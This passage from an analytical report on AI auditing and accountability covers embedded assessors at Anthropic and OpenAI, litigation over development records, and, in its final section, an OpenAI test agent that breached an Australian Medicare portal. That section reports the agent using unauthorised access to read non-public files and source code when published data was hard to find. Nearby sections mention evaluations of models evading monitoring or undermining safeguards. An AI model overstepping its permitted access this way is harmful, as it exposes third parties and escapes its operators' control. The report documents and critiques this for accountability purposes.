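The wider AI auditing industry has the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial tried to remove, and few of the trial's safeguards. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people and 189 organisations that did algorithmic audits or closely related work. They surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leading figures in the industry. Their recommendations include mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, a role for the people most likely to be harmed, and evaluation of the auditors. These recommendations suggest that much of this was still missing in 2022, when a company could commission an audit, choose what it covered and keep the results private.

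Legally requiring audits does not solve all of this. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved with New York City's law on hiring tools. Auditors described trouble getting the data they needed, and participants disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, which the law had left auditors, software vendors and employers to settle among themselves. The people producing the city's published audits did not agree on what the job was, which helps explain why the audits were so hard to interpret.

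Auditors also lack tools for the later parts of their work. Victor Ojewale, Ryan Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 audit practitioners for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* and catalogued several hundred auditing tools. Many of the tools helped auditors set standards or evaluate a system, but far fewer supported accountability more broadly, for example by helping people discover harms or press for a remedy.

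For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Many thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their power, competence or responsibility. Paying auditors more would not fix this problem, because these engineers built one module of a larger product and assumed that such questions belonged to whoever had worked on it before them or would work on it next.

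Suppose a hospital builds a chatbot on another company's model. The model's engineers might assume that the hospital will test it on questions about medicines, because only the hospital knows its patients, while the hospital's staff might assume that the company has already done so, because only the company knows the model. The test could then be missed even if the engineers are honest and diligent. Both organizations could keep accurate records of their own work, and an auditor who inspected either one would find a reasonable explanation for the missing test.

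Widder and Nafus recommend what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman calls "located accountability", in which people answer for what they can see and influence from their own position. They are sceptical of checklists that assume an engineer can see the whole system. A developer could apply this approach by listing in the release record the tests it has left to the customer and having the customer sign for them. The study had 27 participants, so it cannot establish how common the engineers' attitude is, and some may have described their responsibilities more narrowly to an interviewer than they would to an employer. Their attitude is understandable, though, because the industry assembles its products from other people's components.

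### Four levels of assurance

Frontier developers have recently begun to let outsiders examine far more than their finished models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to help readers judge the value of such examinations. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system's properties. As the levels rise, auditors take less on trust and examine more of the organisation.

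Level 1 matched the best practice of the time, and Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider its risks more broadly. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, partly because they require methods that researchers are still developing, such as ways to verify training records.

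Reaching a higher level requires independence as well as access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and the industry in either direction. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. They call for urgent work on alternatives to audited companies paying their auditors.

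### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. It said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Six METR staff received Anthropic equipment and workspace and could use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

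OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations it chose are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models try to undermine their own safeguards. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. This should bring METR closer to answering whether training merely teaches models to evade monitoring, which it could not determine by testing GPT-5.6 Sol from outside.

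Two of these arrangements have public terms detailed enough to compare. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, sets out the conditions for a six-week review of how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar faults.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve the individual staff |
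| Who pays? | METR takes no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| What can the assessor see? | Internal tools and data, and staff in interviews | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts of past runs and safety documents |
| Who can hold back findings? | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication | OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

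METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to level 2, as Brundage and colleagues define it, than Transluce's first pilot does. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It has to ask OpenAI for any further access, but it will publish its requests and whether OpenAI granted them. A fuller assessment is due in early 2027.

Both arrangements remove the fee, which was part of the problem in Gujarat, but still let the company choose its assessor. An organisation that exists to study frontier models needs access to them as much as a commercial auditor needs income, and may be just as reluctant to lose that access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges points out that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time, and that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies.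 Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

METR's published work gives some reason to think that these ties have not silenced it. METR (2026) judged that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its argument, and Anthropic was expected to revise it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A captured auditor would be unlikely to volunteer either point, though neither would have stopped Anthropic from releasing a model.

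Goodfire's role at OpenAI is harder to describe as auditing. Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likens this to contract work. He also notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor can do useful work under such an arrangement, but the public has less reason to treat its approval as independent.

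### Talking to employees

Assessors also need to question the people who keep the records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR conducted about fifteen interviews at Anthropic over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. That is enough to question the people responsible for a few important decisions, but not to learn how a company of Anthropic's size usually behaves.

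OpenAI's assessors face tighter restrictions, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

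The restriction matters most for employees with bad news to report. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a manager cancelled a safety test to meet a launch date. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This concession makes the terms better than those METR accepted in June. But an engineer who has to go through OpenAI to reach the assessor may never mention the cancelled test.

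Lerner and Tetlock's conditions suggest both a strength and a weakness of placing assessors inside the company. Staff who know that an assessor may question them next week have a reason to think carefully before they decide, which an audit after release cannot give them. After several months of sharing an office, however, they will know the assessor's views and which answers the assessor likes. Banking regulators have a similar problem with examiners who work inside a bank for years. Replacing the assessors periodically would help, although few people have the expertise to take over.

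### When readers cannot see the evidence

Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the company as saying it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

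The first large report to appear after that announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had broader terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR had begun the work in August, two months before the announcement. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

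Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. In March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it examined five redactions and thought that disclosing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise found that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

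In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny, the estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the conclusion depends on METR's judgement. Cotra's objection applies especially here, because researchers cannot develop standards for measuring such risks if they never see the evidence.

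On 27 November, a committee of the British Parliament, through its chair, Liam Byrne, requested the unredacted version of METR's report on AI research and development at Anthropic. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused a week later, citing commercial sensitivity, in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White conceded, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne replied the same day, in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is strong, because the risk of helping competitors justifies keeping the evidence from the public but not necessarily from legislators who agree to protect it.

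Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can appeal to it over access or redactions. The committee has authority inside the organisation but does not answer to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. A short delay is sensible when publication would teach criminals how to exploit a fault. The case for delay is much weaker when the finding is that managers ignored a warning, because criminals cannot exploit that.

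### Testing whether the assessors make a difference

Anthropic's expected revision of its February report is a sign that outside review can change what a developer writes, but it does not show that Anthropic trained or released any model differently. To test whether review changes how developers train and release models, researchers would ideally repeat the Gujarat trial with AI developers, assigning independent auditors to some and letting others choose their own.

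There are too few frontier developers for a randomized trial of independent auditors to work well. Suppose six took part and a random draw gave three of them independent auditors. Even if those three all later behaved better than the other three, the result would not be conclusive, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six and the draw would pick the three best-behaved by chance one time in 20. A trial would work better with makers of hiring software, because there are far more of them and one auditor can repeat another's measurement of how often a tool selects women. A city or state that already requires bias audits could assign the auditors at random, pay them from a levy on the industry and recheck a sample of their reports.

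## Lawsuits and investigations that turned on development records

Assessors who work with a company's consent see what the company agrees to show them. Courts and official investigators can demand records that a company would rather keep private, and can question its staff under oath. They may use the records to prove fault (that someone was careless) or cause (that the carelessness led to the harm). Proving one does not prove the other, even for ordinary software, where an engineer can read every line.

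### Toyota's source code

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when the car sped up and crashed, seriously injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. But according to Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents injured people, Toyota could not explain the car's 150-foot skid mark.

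Many other drivers had reported unintended acceleration. NASA examined the throttle software for the American road safety regulator and reported in 2011 that it had found no electronic cause, though it could not rule one out. That April, Toyota agreed to show its source code to people suing it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011). The company said it was confident the review would find no defect. From January 2012, the software engineer Michael Barr led a team of seven engineers that reviewed the code for the plaintiffs' lawyers, as he recounts in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013).

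The Camry's engine computer ran a program divided into tasks, one of which set the throttle. Barr told the jury that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop this task and leave the throttle open, and that the safeguard designed to detect a stopped task would often fail. He also criticised Toyota for having no system to track bugs. A second expert, Philip Koopman, testified that the program had more than 10,000 global variables, which are stored values that any part of a program can change. Each one lets a fault in one part of the program cause problems in another.

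According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy that investigates product hazards, both experts concluded that the system was defective and dangerous. In October 2013 the jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota faces the wrath of a jury* (2013), the company settled before sunrise the next morning and hurried because many other drivers had similar claims.

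The evidence of poor engineering was much stronger than the evidence of what happened in Bookout's car. In *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant wrote that the trial evidence showed plausible ways the software could cause unintended acceleration but did not directly link any of them to the crash. A stopped task would have left no trace for Barr to find. The jurors had to infer the cause from the skid mark, the driver's testimony and the experts' account of the software.

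Beasley Allen also alleges that Toyota withheld some of its source code from NASA and misdescribed the car's memory protection. The firm has an obvious interest in making these claims, but if they are true, private lawyers obtained a fuller record than a government investigation did.

### The Post Office's error logs

The British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office required the subpostmaster who ran it to make up the difference. It also prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. One subpostmaster, Lee Castleton, blamed the computer for a shortfall of about £26,000 and defended himself in court without a lawyer. He lost in 2007, and the judge ordered him to pay the shortfall and £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him.

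Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, had recorded the system's faults throughout. Its support staff logged individual problems in reports called PEAKs and recurring ones in a Known Error Log. Subpostmasters could not see either. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the best evidence was in Fujitsu's files. This was also a clear case of many hands, because Fujitsu knew about the bugs while its customer, the Post Office, brought the prosecutions.

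The records came out only after 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. The Post Office resisted disclosing the Known Error Log, but the claimants' expert eventually examined it along with thousands of PEAKs. In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He compared the Post Office's denials to "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

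The High Court's *Bates v Post Office Appendix 2* (2019) goes through each alleged bug, giving the years in which it occurred and the PEAKs that document it. Few forums have had such a detailed record of what a developer knew and when. Fraser could date a concurrent login bug to 1999 and 2000, for example, and follow the PEAKs to 2002. He did not treat every entry as proof of the subpostmasters' case. He accepted that the PEAKs revealed software faults in the reconciliation of transactions, but found that these could not have affected branch accounts.

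The judgment established that Horizon could create false shortfalls, but not that it had created each claimant's shortfall. The claimants' barristers concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020) that parties need a realistic case supported by careful evidence. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more.

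The subpostmasters suffered long before the Post Office faced consequences. The Post Office settled their lawsuit for £57.75 million just before the judgment, but legal and funding costs left the claimants about £12 million, or roughly £22,000 each. Fujitsu's staff had documented the faults as they found them, as advocates of development records recommend. These records did little good for nearly two decades because the subpostmasters accused of theft had no right to read them and the Post Office had little reason to look.

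### The Uber crash in Tempe and the moral crumple zone

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was both the developer and the deployer. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and Uber's internal procedures with the company's cooperation. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs the crash almost second by second. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions,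 so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but took no action for one second, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to stop the car braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

The Board also found failings in Uber's management. The company had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had no dedicated safety manager, and supervisors seldom checked the videos that would have shown whether drivers were watching the road. In December 2018 the technology news site The Information published a leaked email containing the kind of dated warning that an auditor hopes to find. Robbie Miller, an Uber manager, had written to executives days before the crash that the test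 cars were routinely having accidents and that some of the drivers were poorly trained.

According to the Board, the probable cause was that Vasquez had been looking at her phone instead of the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. But the Board cannot punish anyone, and American law forbids using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

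In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern, in which people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had limited control over. The term comes from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a collision to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light led the operators to believe that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Official accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

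Vasquez is a less sympathetic example than the plant operators. Her job was to watch the road, but a television programme was streaming on her phone. She could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. However, Uber had assigned one person to hours of monotonous watching, which people are known to do badly, and had removed or delayed the other safeguards. Elish's argument applies even when the operator is at fault, as long as the blame she bears is out of proportion to her control. By the Board's account, many decisions at Uber contributed to the death, but Vasquez was the only person convicted over it.

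The investigation produced an unusually full account of how Uber had developed and tested its car, but accountability remained incomplete because prosecutors pursued criminal penalties only against the driver. People who oversee other AI systems, such as a clerk who approves a chatbot's decisions, could become scapegoats in the same way. A developer's records can guard against this if they state how much time and information the overseer needs, and who decided that one person could do the job.

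### Tesla's missing crash data

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

*The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. The police and the plaintiffs asked for the data, but Tesla said for years that it could not find it. The plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who recovered traces of the package from the car's computer and showed that Tesla had received it. Tesla found the data on its servers and denied hiding it on purpose.

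The recovered data helped establish what the car had detected before the crash. As an operating log, it did not show why Tesla allowed drivers to use Autopilot on a road with cross traffic, so the plaintiffs also needed evidence about Autopilot's design and marketing. Their lawyer told the jury that the name "Autopilot" was itself misleading, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

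In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Jurors do not publish their reasons, so nobody can tell how much the missing data influenced the punitive award.

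Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed. Several of Tesla's supporters filed briefs on 9 July. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Three state attorneys general want the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applying that multiple to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million.

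In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes any duty for carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. This objection raises the dispute over industry custom again, and it has the widest implications. If the appeal court agreed, a developer's records might need to prove only that its product had the same safeguards as other products in the industry.

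Unlike Vasquez, McGee did not bear all the blame. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, which suits accidents with several contributors much better than a criminal verdict on one person does.

### How Anthropic acquired its training books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books to train its Claude models. Evidence disclosed before trial showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup quoted the phrase "legal/practice/business slog", which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used to describe what it wanted to avoid.

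The outcome depended on how the books were obtained. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarises Alsup's ruling of June 2025 as allowing AI companies to train on books they had bought legally but not on illegal copies. More precisely, Alsup held that training on the books and scanning purchased copies were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Someone who could examine only the finished model would have struggled to tell which books had been pirated.

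Records also helped determine who could claim. Alsup let authors sue as a group over two of the pirate collections because their catalogues were good enough to identify the books. He excluded a third collection, Books3, partly because its records were too poor. Bad records therefore reduced Anthropic's legal exposure. Presumptions about withheld evidence are meant to correct this kind of perverse incentive, but they might not help here because the people who compiled Books3 had produced the poor catalogue.

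Anthropic agreed in autumn 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each of some 480,000 books. American copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts reserved for wilful infringement. At trial, Anthropic could have owed between $360 million and $72 billion. Evidence about its state of mind mattered because it would have determined where in that range the damages fell.

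The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval to Anthropic's copyright settlement in July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement case and notes that several people have appealed. No jury decided whether Anthropic had infringed wilfully.

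Of these cases, *Bartz* most strongly supports the idea that outsiders can judge developers without understanding their models. The alleged wrong was the copying itself, so nobody had to explain how Claude works. This also limits the precedent, because someone hurt by a chatbot's answer has to connect the developer's conduct to the answer and the answer to the injury.

### What the Raine family alleges about OpenAI's testing

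Matthew and Maria Raine have to show both connections. Their son Adam, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI that August, and no court has yet ruled on whether their allegations are true.

The family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests on its model GPT-4o into one week to launch it a day before a Google event, and that chief executive Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. The complaint bases these claims largely on press reports and public remarks by current and former employees, because the family did not have OpenAI's release file.

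Another allegation relies on OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 (a document published with the model that reports its safety tests), which included results for the older GPT-4o. In the category covering instructions for self-harm, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on single-question tests but 73.5 per cent on tests with several rounds of conversation. The complaint infers that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although it had designed the model for long conversations.

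The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The multi-round tests may also have used harder questions, and results published in 2025 cannot establish everything OpenAI tried in the spring of 2024. The dated test plans and reports would settle the matter. On the day the family sued, OpenAI conceded in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It did not say in the post whether it knew this before the launch, which is crucial to determining fault.

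The complaint also compares successive versions of OpenAI's published rules for its models. It alleges that five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse requests about self-harm with a rule that it should not "change or quit the conversation". Under the new rule, as the complaint quotes it, ChatGPT should also encourage users to seek support and provide crisis resources. The version history can prove that the rule changed and when, but the reason would be in internal discussions.

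OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court response, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also said in the filing that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release (*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). OpenAI said separately that the family had quoted the conversations selectively, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal (*Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, 2025). Only OpenAI has the full record of its tests, although both sides have the conversations.

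The family may not be able to examine that record in court for a long time. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued in February, Judge Stephen Murphy combined the case with 11 others, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a judge could take charge of the group. During the pause, the parties had to keep negotiating outstanding requests for evidence but could not ask the court to enforce them. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen lawsuits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more in October and expects them to join the group.

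### How the records came out

In most of these cases, outsiders obtained the most important records through a lawsuit:

| Case | Main record | How outsiders obtained it | Who bore the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bookout v. Toyota* | Source code and engineering practices | Toyota agreed to show them during litigation | Toyota |
| *Bates v. Post Office* | Fujitsu's error logs | Disclosure in the lawsuit, after resistance | Subpostmasters for years, then the Post Office |
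| Uber crash in Tempe | Driving data and safety procedures | Uber gave them to federal investigators | The safety driver, although Uber settled with the family |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Crash data | The plaintiffs' expert found traces in the car | Tesla and the driver, with Tesla's appeal pending |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Evidence of how it acquired books | Disclosure in the lawsuit | Anthropic, with appeals pending |
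| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Published test results and rules | OpenAI published them | Undecided |

Uber came closest to volunteering its internal records, but it gave them to an agency that could have issued a subpoena. None of the companies is known to have given its important internal files to the injured people before a lawsuit or an investigation began. Their lawyers would probably have advised against it.

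Companies continue to resist disclosure even after a lawsuit starts. In a copyright case in New York, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over staff messages about its training process and its deletion of books from a pirate library, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The next month she extended the order to messages with the company's lawyers about the deletion, writing that they were likely to help show whether any infringement was wilful (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). The newspapers in the case also won access to 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, though OpenAI tried more than once to prevent this.

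*Raine* is the exception in the table, and it may discourage developers from publishing unflattering results. OpenAI published a test result that reflected poorly on its older model, and the family's lawyers used it against the company. A developer that had published nothing would have given them less evidence. This is a good argument for making such disclosures compulsory, so that companies don't take on extra legal risk by being candid.

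### Fault without cause

The records in *Bookout* and the Horizon litigation were better evidence of fault than of cause. Investigators could explain the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's software, unlike a single large neural network, had separate components that recorded how they classified each object.

The outcome of a lawsuit over a skipped AI safety test may depend on the release decision as much as on the test. Suppose a developer carelessly skipped a safety test before releasing a chatbot, which later gave a patient a dangerous dose. An expert estimates that the test had an 80 per cent chance of exposing the fault, but developers who find such faults fix them only half the time. The chance that the test would have prevented the injury is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. A court that requires the patient to prove that carelessness more likely than not caused the injury would reject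 the claim, even though the developer was plainly at fault. If the developer could have delayed the release until it had fixed the fault, the chance would rise to 80 per cent and the patient could win.

### The disputes that courts never see

Lawsuits like these are not a reliable way to estimate how often developers are careless, because the disputes that reach court are not a representative sample. The injured person has to suspect the software, find a lawyer and have enough money to wait for a result. Companies can then settle the most embarrassing claims in private. The legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the cases that go to trial tend to be the close ones, since both sides have reason to settle when the result is predictable.

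Suppose there are 100 disputes about AI products and the developer was careless in 40 of them. If lawyers sue in 30 of those 40 cases but in only 10 of the other 60, three-quarters of the lawsuits will involve a careless developer. An observer who looked only at lawsuits would overestimate how common carelessness is. The observer could also underestimate it if the most careless developers keep so few records that lawyers decline to sue them.

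*Bookout* shows how misleading one famous case can be. Toyota had won three earlier trials over unintended acceleration, the latest two weeks before, and hundreds of claims were pending, according to *Jury Finds Reckless Disregard in Toyota Unintended Acceleration Death*. In the first of those trials, which concerned floor mats in a different model, the jury took less than an hour to side with Toyota. People remember *Bookout* because experts had read the code and the jury believed them. There is no comparable list of lawsuits that failed because the important record never existed or nobody found it.

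## Evidence from AI agents that act and write software on their own

Jean Bookout and the British subpostmasters knew that something had gone wrong, so their lawyers could ask for records. When an AI agent enters someone else's computer system, the owner may never find out. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government website, and the government did not learn of this until September.

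### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs the website, which publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products, and did not plan to release it. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's statement, reports that the model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI wanted it to use published statistics. The model had trouble finding them, gained access that OpenAI had not authorised, and read internal files and source code. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

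On 23 November, at a senator's request, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Most of the timeline below comes from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on those documents. The information about the report to the national cyber security centre comes from *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

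| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaches the Medicare portal |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI begins to review its earlier training and testing runs |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the Medicare breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
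| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, discusses it at a press conference |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach. For the first 54 of those days, the company had records of the agent's actions but apparently had not looked at them. For the other 29, its security team knew about the breach but Services Australia did not.

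A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days between 12 August and Australia being told. Australia would have heard 26 days sooner under a 72-hour limit like the one New York has enacted, and two weeks sooner under California's 15-day limit. Neither limit would have made OpenAI read its logs in June. That would have required a duty to monitor agents while they run.

### Who had the logs, and what they could settle

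OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the 29-day delay to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, and had since learned that it is better to give people partial information early. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

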